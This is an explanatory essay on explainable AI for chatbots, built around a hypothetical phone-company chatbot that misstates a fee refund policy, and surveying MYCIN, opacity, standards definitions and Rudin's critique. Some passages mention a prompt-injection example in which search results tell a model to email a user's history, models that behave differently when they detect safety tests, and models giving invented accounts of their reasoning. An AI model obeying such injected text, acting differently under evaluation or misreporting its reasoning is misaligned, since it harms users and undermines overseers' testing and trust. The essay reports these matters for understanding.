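# Explainable AI and the Trust, Accountability and Legality of Chatbots

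## Why a chatbot's answers are hard to account for

Explainable AI is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems and their outputs understandable to people. Work on it began long before today's chatbots, and by the mid-1970s researchers at Stanford University had a medical program that could explain its advice. The terms for its aim include transparency, interpretability and explainability, which have different meanings. Researchers, ethicists and regulators often treat explanation as a condition for trusting a chatbot, holding its makers to account and using it lawfully.

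A chatbot is a program that converses with people. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from text to predict the next piece of text. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). They found that 87% had heard of chatbots and about half used them, but only 18% felt very or extremely confident using them.

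Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot whether the application fee for a new contract is refundable if the application fails. The chatbot says it is, but the company never refunds the fee. The customer pays and applies. The chatbot then sends the customer's details to a scoring program, which estimates how likely people are to fall behind on their bills. The program returns a low score, and the chatbot writes that the company cannot offer a contract. The customer has lost the fee, and nobody at the company wrote or approved either message.

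### How the answer comes about

The model behind the phone company's chatbot belongs to another firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a customer service chatbot as an example of how companies use such models. It also describes how developers build the models in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. Whenever it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Nobody writes a rule about refunds at any stage. The finished model is a very long list of unlabelled numbers, with hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models.

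To write an answer, the model takes in the conversation as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Suppose the model gives "non-refundable" a probability of 0.7 and "refundable" 0.2 after "The application fee is", treating each word as one token. If the software draws in proportion to those numbers, about one in five customers who ask the same question will be wrongly told that the fee is refundable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this sampling with older, deterministic rule-based programs, which always give the same output for the same input.

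Nothing in this procedure requires the answer to be true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of one of the company's Claude models to see why it sometimes made things up. The researchers found that the model declined questions by default, but that signs of a familiar name switched this default off. When the name was familiar but the model had no facts about it, the model could invent an answer. A well-known phone company's name could conceivably have that effect, though a customer could not tell from the answer whether it had.

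The customer's question is also only part of the text that the model processes. It follows the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over anything the user types. Both the model's developer and the company that deploys it can write such instructions, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that users mostly cannot see when one layer overrides another. The phone company might instruct the chatbot to be encouraging and to keep people from abandoning an application, which would work against an honest answer about fees. Companies can also change these instructions at any time without retraining the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, recall that the chatbot Grok began producing hate speech in July 2025, which its maker, xAI, blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

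More text enters the conversation while it is under way. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks for a basketball score. The model writes a search command, the software around it runs the search and pastes the results into the conversation, and the model continues. One of the results contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. It reaches the model in the same form as the score. The phone company's chatbot would fetch help pages and call the scoring program in much the same way. The customer then sees one fluent paragraph that merges retrieval, ranking, synthesis and framing, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes.

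So the same wrong sentence about the fee could have appeared on the screen because the help page was outdated, because an instruction was badly worded, because the model had the correct page and still wrote "refundable", or because it had no page and guessed.

### MYCIN, a program that could list its rules

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases, left no such doubt about how it worked. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* divides it into a consultation program that questioned the physician and produced a diagnosis and a treatment, an explanation program that justified what the consultation program did, and a third program that experts used to update its knowledge. That knowledge was mostly rules the team had taken from experts. In English, Rule 009 is roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain)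 and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

MYCIN's rules were built from about 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English. The program also kept a record of the consultation as a tree, which held every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example of the resulting explanations. At a prompt for whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program displays a reply explaining that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. The reply lists three facts already established and cites Rule 037, under which an infection from outside the hospital would point to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up the tree to the larger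 goal and Rule 003. The physician can also type HOW to move down the tree and see how a fact was established. For one fact, MYCIN cites Rule 027; for the gram stain, it shows that the physician supplied the information in answer to question 11.

These explanations were reliable because the program printed a translation of the rule it was actually using. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature began as a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in program code, and the team then saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

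According to the same history, though, MYCIN lacked "support knowledge", meaning the reasons a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. It could cite Rule 037 but could not explain why it matters medically where the patient fell ill. It also could not follow a dialogue, so physicians had to spell out each question in full. A chatbot is far better at both. It can discuss hospital infections at any length and keep track of what the user asked a minute ago.

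A chatbot has no record of rules to explain its answers. If a customer asks the phone company's chatbot why it called the fee refundable, it will generate a reason by the same process that generated the answer. The reason may be right, but nothing guarantees it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by running two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

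### What disclosure could cure

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who don't), and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure, the remedy people most often propose, works much better on some of these than on others.

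If secrecy is the only obstacle to explaining an answer, disclosure removes it. The system prompt is the clearest case, because it is written in ordinary language that most customers could read. Yet most providers keep theirs confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), and many instruct their models not to reveal them. Publishing a prompt gives away proprietary work and may help attackers get around safeguards, though some companies do it anyway. Rost's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, but it is a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess. The phone company's scoring program may well be similar. If it adds up points for income and missed payments, disclosing the formula and the customer's data would show exactly what led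 to the refusal.

The public's lack of technical knowledge is a separate problem, because people can't use information they don't understand. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, which asked what a chatbot does when someone puts a question to it. Only 28% chose the answer that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better than everyone else. The database answer is understandable, since some chatbots do fetch help pages, but the model still composes the reply. Asked how such systems learn to write, a third of respondents thought that programmers had written down the rules, much as they did for MYCIN. Giving these respondents the model's weights would not help them. They need teaching, or an expert to read the disclosed material on their behalf.

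Disclosing how a machine learning system works may not explain its answers, because its scale and form make it hard even for experts to understand. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) calls this opacity "per se", meaning that specialists may be able to inspect a system's logic and still not understand it. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, yet it wrote in March 2025 that their strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". Its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short and simple prompts, and a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human effort. Such tracing requires access to the weights, but access isn't enough. Rost adds that some advanced models detect when they are undergoing a safety test and behave differently, so even an evaluator with full access may misjudge them. This is a greater concern for regulating frontier models than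 for checking a chatbot's answers about phone fees.

Disclosure would help considerably in the phone company's case. The system prompt, the retrieved pages and a log of the call to the scoring program would show whether an old page or a careless instruction was present when the chatbot gave its answer. These records would not prove that the page or instruction caused the error, but the company could remove it and see whether the error stopped. The error is harder to explain if every text given to the model was correct and it still wrote "refundable".

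### Who would ask what

The people with an interest in the case would not all want the same explanation, and some would not be looking for one at all.

| Who asks | About the fee | About the refused contract |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Will the company pay me back? Why did the chatbot give me a wrong answer? | Why did the company turn me down, and what would have changed the result? Did a person look at my case? |
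| The company | Did an instruction, a help page or the model cause the error? How many other customers got the same answer? | Did the chatbot send the right data and report the score correctly? |
| A regulator | Did the company test the chatbot before using it? Did customers know they were dealing with a machine? | Does the scoring program treat some groups worse than others? Can customers contest a refusal? |
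| A court | Was it reasonable for the customer to rely on the answer? Who bears the loss? | Did the company owe the customer reasons, and did it give them? |

The company's question about the fee is the only one in that column that requires examining the model itself, and the company asks it to fix the problem. The customer would probably accept the money without an explanation.

### Three claims about explanation

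The oldest of the three claims is that people need explanations to trust a system. MYCIN's developers expected physicians to reject advice given without reasons, and the 200 physicians they later surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable program. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, whose opacity can make them unpredictable and so lower users' trust. The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, but it could not show whether explanations would lead them to rely on the program when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

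A second claim concerns accountability, which means having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. According to this claim, nobody can properly answer for the chatbot's promise of a refund if nobody can say why the chatbot made it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) identifies two ideas in the complaint that AI is a "black box": that we do not know how the system works, and that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. The claim depends on the first leading to the second. But the conduct in question is the phone company's, and the company may be able to account for its testing, its instructions and its decision to let a chatbot talk about fees, even if it cannot account for the model.

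The legality claim is that a company may lawfully use a chatbot only if someone can explain its outputs. MYCIN's developers also made a version of this claim, reasoning that physicians are legally responsible for what they do and so had to understand why the program's recommendations were appropriate. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* raises the possibility that using an opaque system is negligent if its unpredictability could lead to dangers that the user can foresee. Two legal duties are easy to confuse here. The law might require the phone company to tell the customer why it refused the contract. It might also require the company to refund the fee, whatever caused the chatbot's mistake and whether or not anyone finds the cause.

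## Five words for understanding an AI system, and how they differ

A demand for an explainable chatbot can mean several things, because researchers and standards bodies do not agree on what "explainable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers used the related word "interpretability" as if it were a technical term, although it had no agreed meaning. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, searched ten years of conference proceedings for such words and looked at the words around them. In papers on language processing, "explain" and its relatives tended to appear near "features" and "examples", and in papers on neural networks near "methods" and "algorithms". The search was crude, since it matched strings of letters and would also have caught researchers explaining their own results, but the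 findings fit Lipton's complaint. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined.

The most common words are transparency, interpretability, explainability, comprehensibility and intelligibility. Ethicists add "explicability", a principle that combines understanding a system with holding someone accountable for it. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so a company may supply one when its customers wanted a different one.

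### Transparency

In computer science, a transparent model is usually one that a person can understand. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean the opposite of opacity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is more specific, requiring that a person be able to grasp mechanistically how the model arrives at its decisions.

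Standards bodies use "transparency" in a different sense, to mean that information about a system is available. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with an AI system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which publish their AI standards jointly, have a similar definition in their 2022 standard on AI terminology, under which a system is transparent if appropriate information about it reaches the relevant stakeholders. This information can cover the system's performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. A later ISO/IEC standard on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, also has a heading for environmental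 disclosures.

The two definitions differ slightly, because NIST requires information to be available and ISO/IEC requires it to reach the customers. If the phone company put its system prompt on a web page that nobody visits, the prompt would be available but would hardly have reached the customers. NIST reduces this difference by adding that "meaningful" transparency suits the information to the recipient's role and knowledge. Neither definition requires a company to show that anyone understood what it disclosed.

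An open-weight language model, which anyone can download, is quite transparent in the standards bodies' sense because anyone can inspect every number in it. It isn't transparent in the computer scientists' sense, because hardly anyone can learn from those numbers why it called a fee refundable. In 2025 ISO/IEC published a specification on explainability, and the draft from March of that year splits the phrase "black box" into two terms. A *closed box* is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* is a system whose structure does not show intelligibly how it decides, which the draft notes is usually the case when the structure has millions of parameters. The chatbot is both to the phone company's customer, but only opaque to the firm that developed the model. If that firm published the weights, the model would be only opaque to everyone else too.

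### Interpretability

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. It depends on whether the designers built the model in a form that people can follow, not on anything the model does to explain itself. Their survey also defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which sounds active. The survey relies more on the passive definition, and later repeats that interpretability comes from a model's design.

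Lipton broke the idea down into three levels, though he filed them under transparency. They are easiest to see in a small model. Suppose the phone company's scoring program uses this formula, and the company offers a contract to anyone with 50 points or more:

score = 60 − 15 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 2 × (full years in current job)

The customer has missed one payment and has been in the same job for a year, so their score is 60 − 15 + 2 = 47.

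This formula is *simulatable*, Lipton's term for a model that a person can work through from input to output in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he points out that human limits restrict how much people can disagree about it. A language model far exceeds those limits. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses all of them for each token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token.

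Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have over a million end points, yet each applicant goes through only 20 questions. A clerk could check one refusal against the tree in a minute or two and still not know how it treats applicants in general. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to make a single prediction.

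A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The scoring formula is decomposable because 15 points is the penalty for a missed payment. It would not be if its inputs were "segment factor 7" and "segment factor 12", even if the sum were just as easy. Lipton warns against reading too much into the individual parts. A model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 15-point penalty could shrink or grow if the company added income to the formula, even though missed payments mattered as much as before.

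Lipton's remaining level, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the procedure that trained the model. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs as this formula does, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Nobody could prove this for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. Later authors use the term differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues apply it to the user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. A claim of algorithmic transparency in a recent paper may therefore not be about training.

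Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also hold that the levels nest, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This seems wrong, at least for Lipton's versions. A customer could do the sum with "segment factor 7" by hand without knowing what any part of it meant. Checking for each property separately is safer.

ISO/IEC's draft has a term close to the passive idea, "intrinsic interpretability", which a model has if its structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. This definition does not require openness. The phone company could keep its formula secret, and the formula would be just as interpretable to the few employees with access. Real credit scoring is fairly similar to this example. Lipton cites a 2011 report in which FICO, an American credit-scoring company, named interpretability as a reason for using logistic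 regression, a method that also adds up weighted inputs. But he notes that borrowers can raise such scores without becoming any better at repaying, for instance by asking for higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same.

A person can also follow a model perfectly and still not know why its rules hold. Lipton describes a model, developed by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but the model didn't record this reason, so someone had to know it from elsewhere. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that kept the asthma patients alive. MYCIN had the same gap when it cited rules without the medical knowledge behind them. Doran and colleagues make the general point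 that rules help explain how a system decides, but not why.

### Explainability

For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, explainability is the active counterpart of interpretability. It covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its inner workings, and developers can add it to a model that nobody could otherwise follow. They call an AI system explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience. The definition specifies an audience because the same details may be clear to one person and useless to another. For example, people without training may need charts before they can use even a linear formula.

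ISO/IEC has defined explainability at least three times. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (TR 29119-11, 2020) defines it as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result. The 2022 terminology standard defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (TS 6254, 2025) defines it as the property of a system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour.

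None of these definitions states outright that the explanation must be true. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, put that condition in. They divide explainability into interpretability, by which they mean how well people can understand an explanation, and fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation describes the model. Each has two parts:

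- An explanation is interpretable if it has *clarity* (it gives a single rationale, and a similar one for similar cases) and *parsimony* (it is compact).
- An explanation is faithful if it has *completeness* (it gives enough information to compute the output) and *soundness* (it is true to the model).

"You have missed a payment" would be a sound and compact explanation of the customer's refusal, but it would be incomplete because nobody could calculate 47 from it. Printing the formula on the refusal letter would meet every condition. With a language model, the conditions conflict, because enough information to compute its answer would include billions of weights, so a complete explanation couldn't be compact. Doran and colleagues doubt that completeness is always desirable, since a good doctor simplifies a complex diagnosis for the patient.

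Lipton gives an early example of an explanation that could be convincing without being true. One research group trained a model to put into words the strategy of a separate program that had learned to play a game. The model learned from human players' explanations of their own moves, so its explanations could sound sensible but have little to do with the program's choices. Lipton adds that people do this too. Admissions officers have credited decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" where journalists and social scientists found racial or gender discrimination.

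Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report also known as NISTIR 8312, deal with this by setting separate requirements. The report does not demand that every AI system be explainable, but proposes that any system meant to be so should meet all four:

- *Explanation.* The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. This principle alone sets no standard of quality.
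- *Meaningful.* The intended recipients understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy.* The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits.* The system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Suppose the phone company's chatbot writes that the fee is refundable "because our terms and conditions allow it", but the log shows that it never retrieved the terms. It meets the first two principles, because it gave a reason and the customer understood it, but it fails on explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues rightly separate this from decision accuracy, since a chatbot might give a wrong answer and truthfully report that it relied on an outdated help page. The knowledge limits principle would have helped the customer most here, because a chatbot that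 declined to answer when it found no page about fees would have cost nobody any money and would not have needed to explain anything.

### Comprehensibility

The word "comprehensibility" goes back to programs that learned rules from examples. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. They trace it to Ryszard Michalski, who wanted machine learning to produce descriptions like those a human expert might write, made up of single "chunks" of information. Comprehensibility is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually measure the model's complexity instead.

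A system can be too large to comprehend even when every part of it is readable. If a credit policy has 10,000 rules in plain English, any clerk could explain a single rule, but no clerk could take in the whole policy or notice that two rules 3,000 places apart treat the same customer differently. Conversely, what a neural network has learned can be comprehensible even though its weights are unreadable. A researcher may find that five short rules reproduce nearly all of the network's decisions, though the rules may be wrong about the rest.

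Doran and colleagues divide AI systems into opaque ones, whose workings the user cannot see; interpretable ones, whose mathematics the user can study and understand; and comprehensible ones, which produce symbols, usually words or images, along with their output. The user works out from these symbols how the input relates to the output. If a program classifies a photograph as a factory scene and also labels the objects in it, a viewer can see that those objects belong in a factory. Because the user does the reasoning, comprehensibility comes in degrees and varies from user to user.

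A comprehensible system in this sense may be completely opaque inside. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) calls such a system a "communicating black box". Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who tells a patient which test results point to the diagnosis without explaining how the tests work. The same doctor resembles an interpretable model when setting out the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis for medical colleagues. Doran and colleagues conclude that neither type is better in general, because the right choice depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

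A chatbot fits this description, since it produces many words that the user can easily relate to the question. Doran and colleagues worried that different people would build different explanations from the symbols, which at the time were things like image labels and visualisations. A chatbot's user does not have to build an explanation, because the words already form an argument. Doran and colleagues hoped for a fourth type, a "truly explainable" system, in which a reasoning engine would combine the symbols with a body of knowledge and deduce why the system had reached its decision. A chatbot can write what looks like such a deduction, but it may not describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

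*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that a comprehensible system must be interactive, so that people can intervene as well as read. Chatbots also meet this requirement, at least superficially. ISO/IEC's draft has no entry for comprehensibility, and NIST's framework does not list it among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Intelligibility

Researchers have used "intelligibility" in at least three ways. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it to mean understandability, where a person understands what a model does without needing an account of its internal structure, as most people understand a pocket calculator. Lipton reports that Yin Lou and colleagues used the word for models whose separate parts make sense, a property he calls decomposability. Markus and colleagues report a third use, in which a system is intelligible to the extent that a person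 can predict how changing it would affect the output.

All three depend on who is trying to understand. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe understanding as involving both the model and the person, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) also links it to the recipient's cognitive abilities and expertise. ISO/IEC's draft does not define this word either, and the nearest equivalent from a standards body is NIST's "meaningful" principle. Phillips and colleagues add that what people find meaningful changes as they gain experience with a system, so a notice that confuses a new customer may be clear to an employee who reads 50 a day.

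Intelligibility does not require explaining any particular answer. Nearly every customer would understand "This chatbot is sometimes wrong about fees, so check the price list," though it gives no reason for anything the chatbot has written. Conversely, an engineer's trace of the computation could explain an answer accurately and in detail but mean nothing to the customer.

The company could easily test intelligibility by showing 100 customers the refusal letter and asking which change would have led to an offer, two more years in the same job or a move to a different address. By the formula, two more years would have brought the score to 51, and the address makes no difference. If most of the customers have to guess, the letter isn't intelligible to the people it was meant for. Checking their answers against the program as well as the letter would also expose a letter that was clear but false.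 In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a more demanding standard. His highest grade of machine learning was a system that could teach people what it had learned, so that they then did the task better themselves.

### Whether some of the words can go

Markus and colleagues would drop several of these terms. They treat comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability as part of interpretability, and call a model transparent if it is interpretable by itself. They see no practical use for Doran's distinction between interpretable systems and comprehensible but opaque ones, because explanations will be less accurate if nobody can inspect a model's workings, and fidelity already covers that. They regard intelligibility as one way of measuring interpretability, not as a separate goal.

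This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to help people design explainable systems for health care. It works less well for the phone company. Suppose the refusal letter gives the true formula but the company lets no outsider examine the program. The explanation then has perfect fidelity, but neither the customer nor a regulator can know that. An explanation's accuracy is therefore separate from whether anyone can check it, which depends on access. Merging the words for understanding also has a drawback. Markus and colleagues accept that their terms depend on the user, who might be a developer, an owner or a clinician. A chatbot's developer and its customers share so little knowledge that, with a single word for "understandable", readers would keep having to ask who is supposed to understand.

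### Where NIST and ISO/IEC conflict

In NIST's framework, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. In the case of the refused contract, the log shows what happened: the chatbot sent the customer's data to the scoring program, received a 47 and wrote a refusal. The formula shows how the system made the decision. To make the decision interpretable, the company would have to tell the customer that a score under 50 means a higher risk of unpaid bills than the company is willing to accept.

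ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes these terms differently from NIST's framework. In the introduction, ISO/IEC acknowledges the field's "terminological inconsistency" and adopts explainability as an umbrella term. The specification then defines explainability as concerning the reasons for a system's behaviour. A supplier that tells customers why its system turned them down is therefore providing explainability under TS 6254 and interpretability under NIST's framework.

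NIST and ISO/IEC disagree more fundamentally about interpretability, because they apply the word to different things. NIST uses it for the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. ISO/IEC's draft uses "intrinsic interpretability" for a property of a model's structure. The scoring formula has that property even if the customer doesn't know what a score of 47 means. A clear note explaining the 47 would help with interpretability in NIST's sense, even if the score came from an enormous neural network.

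Like NIST, TR 29119-11 ties explainability to how a system came up with its result, but it defines explainability as a level of understanding, which is a fact about people. Taken literally, this definition implies that a chatbot would become more explainable if its testers were better trained. ISO/IEC still lists the 2020 report as published, so its definition remains in circulation alongside the later ones. NIST has not been consistent either. Its draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) defined all three words by how people perceive a system. Transparency was about whether the output was enough to judge compliance, explainability about whether people could easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability about whether the output helped them make a meaningful decision. Little more than a year later, the framework defined transparency by the availability of information.

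The disagreement about truth probably matters most for chatbots. ISO/IEC's draft of TS 6254 distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which would be sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it was a cause. An explanation may express either. Suppose the chatbot had refused the contract because of a garbled instruction, then wrote that the customer's score was too low. Suppose also that the score really was low enough to justify refusal. Under the draft's definitions, the chatbot's statement is a justification and so can be an explanation. It would fail Phillips and colleagues' accuracy principle, and Markus and colleagues would not accept it as faithful.

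These differences could lead to expensive disputes. If the phone company's contract with its supplier requires "explainability" without defining it, the supplier could hand over a technical description of the model and cite NIST, while the company could cite TS 6254 and say it expected customers to learn why they were refused. Lipton's 2016 advice to fix a specific definition before making any claim about interpretability still holds. A buyer would do well to write down the question it wants answered, who must understand the answer, and whether the answer must be true of the system or only give a good reason.

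### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that people making serious decisions about others should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than build opaque models and explain them afterwards.

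Her argument begins with fidelity. Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one. If the simple model matched the complicated one in every case, nobody would need the complicated one, and if it doesn't, it is wrong somewhere. A simple model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell whether their case is among them.

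Even a close match can mislead about the reasons, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a statistical model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on age and criminal history in a way their model did not capture, so that race acted as a proxy for what the model missed. Outsiders could not settle the question by inspecting COMPAS, because its method is secret.

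Rudin argues that opaque models are not usually much more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages and previous offences. If she is right, accuracy is not usually a good reason to accept the drawbacks of opaque models. On data from a Florida county, her group's method produced a list of three rules, using only age, sex and the number of prior offences, that predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well.

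The dilemma is weaker than it looks against explanations that are partial but not false. "With two more years in your job you would have scored 51" is exactly true, though it doesn't describe the whole program. Rudin's objection therefore applies mainly to simplified copies of a model. Whether transparent models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is also more disputed than her examples suggest. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that performance and transparency trade off against each other. Lipton warned against giving up predictive power merely to please institutions that distrust new methods. In a case he had studied with co-authors, linear models came close to a neural network's performance only when their inputs were so heavily processed that the models were no longer decomposable. This work may contradict Rudin less than it seems to, because Lipton's case used sequences of clinical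 measurements over time, while her claim is strongest for well-structured tables of data.

The phone company's scoring program is the sort of system she had in mind. It has a few inputs with obvious meanings, and a refusal matters to the person who gets it. If a one-line formula predicts unpaid bills as well as a neural network, the company has little excuse for using the network.

Rudin's rule applies where an interpretable model does the job equally well, and no list of rules or short formula can hold an open-ended conversation as the model behind a chatbot does. MYCIN was about as interpretable as a program can be, and it could not follow a dialogue. A token such as "refundable" also contributes something different in every sentence, so a weight attached to it has no fixed meaning, whereas "missed payments" means the same thing for every applicant. Interpretable models do not have to be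 tiny, and Rudin's group has built neural networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with typical examples. A person can point to a bird's beak, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be in a model that answers questions about anything.

A company can accept her argument and still use a chatbot, because it can choose which tasks to give the language model. The phone company could have its staff write the sentence about the fee, and let the model only pick it from a list and display it unchanged. The model might pick the wrong sentence, but it could not invent a refund policy, and the company would know who wrote every statement about money that its customers read. Similarly, the company can keep using the formula to decide on the contract, and have the chatbot pass on the result along with the points.

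### The five words applied to the phone company's chatbot

The table assumes that the company uses the scoring formula above, and that the chatbot composes its own answers about fees.

| Word | The answer about the fee | The refused contract |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Partial. The company can disclose the system prompt, the help pages and the log. Only the model's developer can release the weights. | Up to the company, which can disclose the formula and the customer's data or keep both secret. |
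| Interpretability | Very low. Nobody can follow the answer through the weights. | High. Anyone who has the formula can do the sum. |
| Explainability | Limited. The records may point to a likely cause, and the reason the chatbot gives may be invented. | High. One missed payment cost 15 points, and the customer fell 3 points short. |
| Comprehensibility | Low. Testers can summarise how often the chatbot gets fees wrong, but nobody can write out all that the model has learned. | High. The whole policy fits on one line. |
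| Intelligibility | High for the answer, which was clear and false. Low for any technical account of how it came about. | Depends on the letter. "Your score is 47" tells most customers nothing; the points for each item would tell them a lot. |

The message about the fee did best on intelligibility, and this was part of the harm. The customer understood it and paid.

From here on, *transparency* means that information about a system is available, whether or not anyone understands it. Standards bodies use the word in roughly this way. It also suits legal duties of disclosure, which a company can fulfil or breach however much its customers understand. In the computer scientists' sense, the word would mean nearly the same as interpretability. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a system works from its own structure, as in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' passive sense.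 NIST defines it as the meaning of an output to its user, which fits better under *intelligibility*. Intelligibility is whether the intended audience understands what it is told or shown. *Comprehensibility* is whether what a model has learned can be expressed in a form and size that a person can absorb. Doran and colleagues' definition doesn't help in judging chatbots, because nearly all of them would meet it by producing words.

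*Explainability* is the capacity to give reasons why a system produced a particular output. This is narrower than the umbrella term in TS 6254, and it leaves open whether the reasons are true. Markus and colleagues include truth in their definition, but people call a chatbot's reasons explanations before anyone has checked them, so we use a separate word for truth. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output, and merely *plausible* if it only sounds right.

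## Ways to explain a chatbot's answer, and whether they are true

Researchers can rarely check directly whether an explanation is faithful because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a correct explanation of a language model's answer to compare it with. In most tests, they therefore change something and see what happens. For example, if a chatbot says its answer came from a help page, a tester can alter the page, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

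The phone company could explain its chatbot's messages in at least five ways. It could measure how much each input contributed, work out what would have changed the outcome, show the sources the answer cites, ask the chatbot for its reasons, or have specialists examine the chatbot's neural network. These methods give different information, so a customer can get a true explanation and still not learn what they wanted to know.

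### Feature attribution

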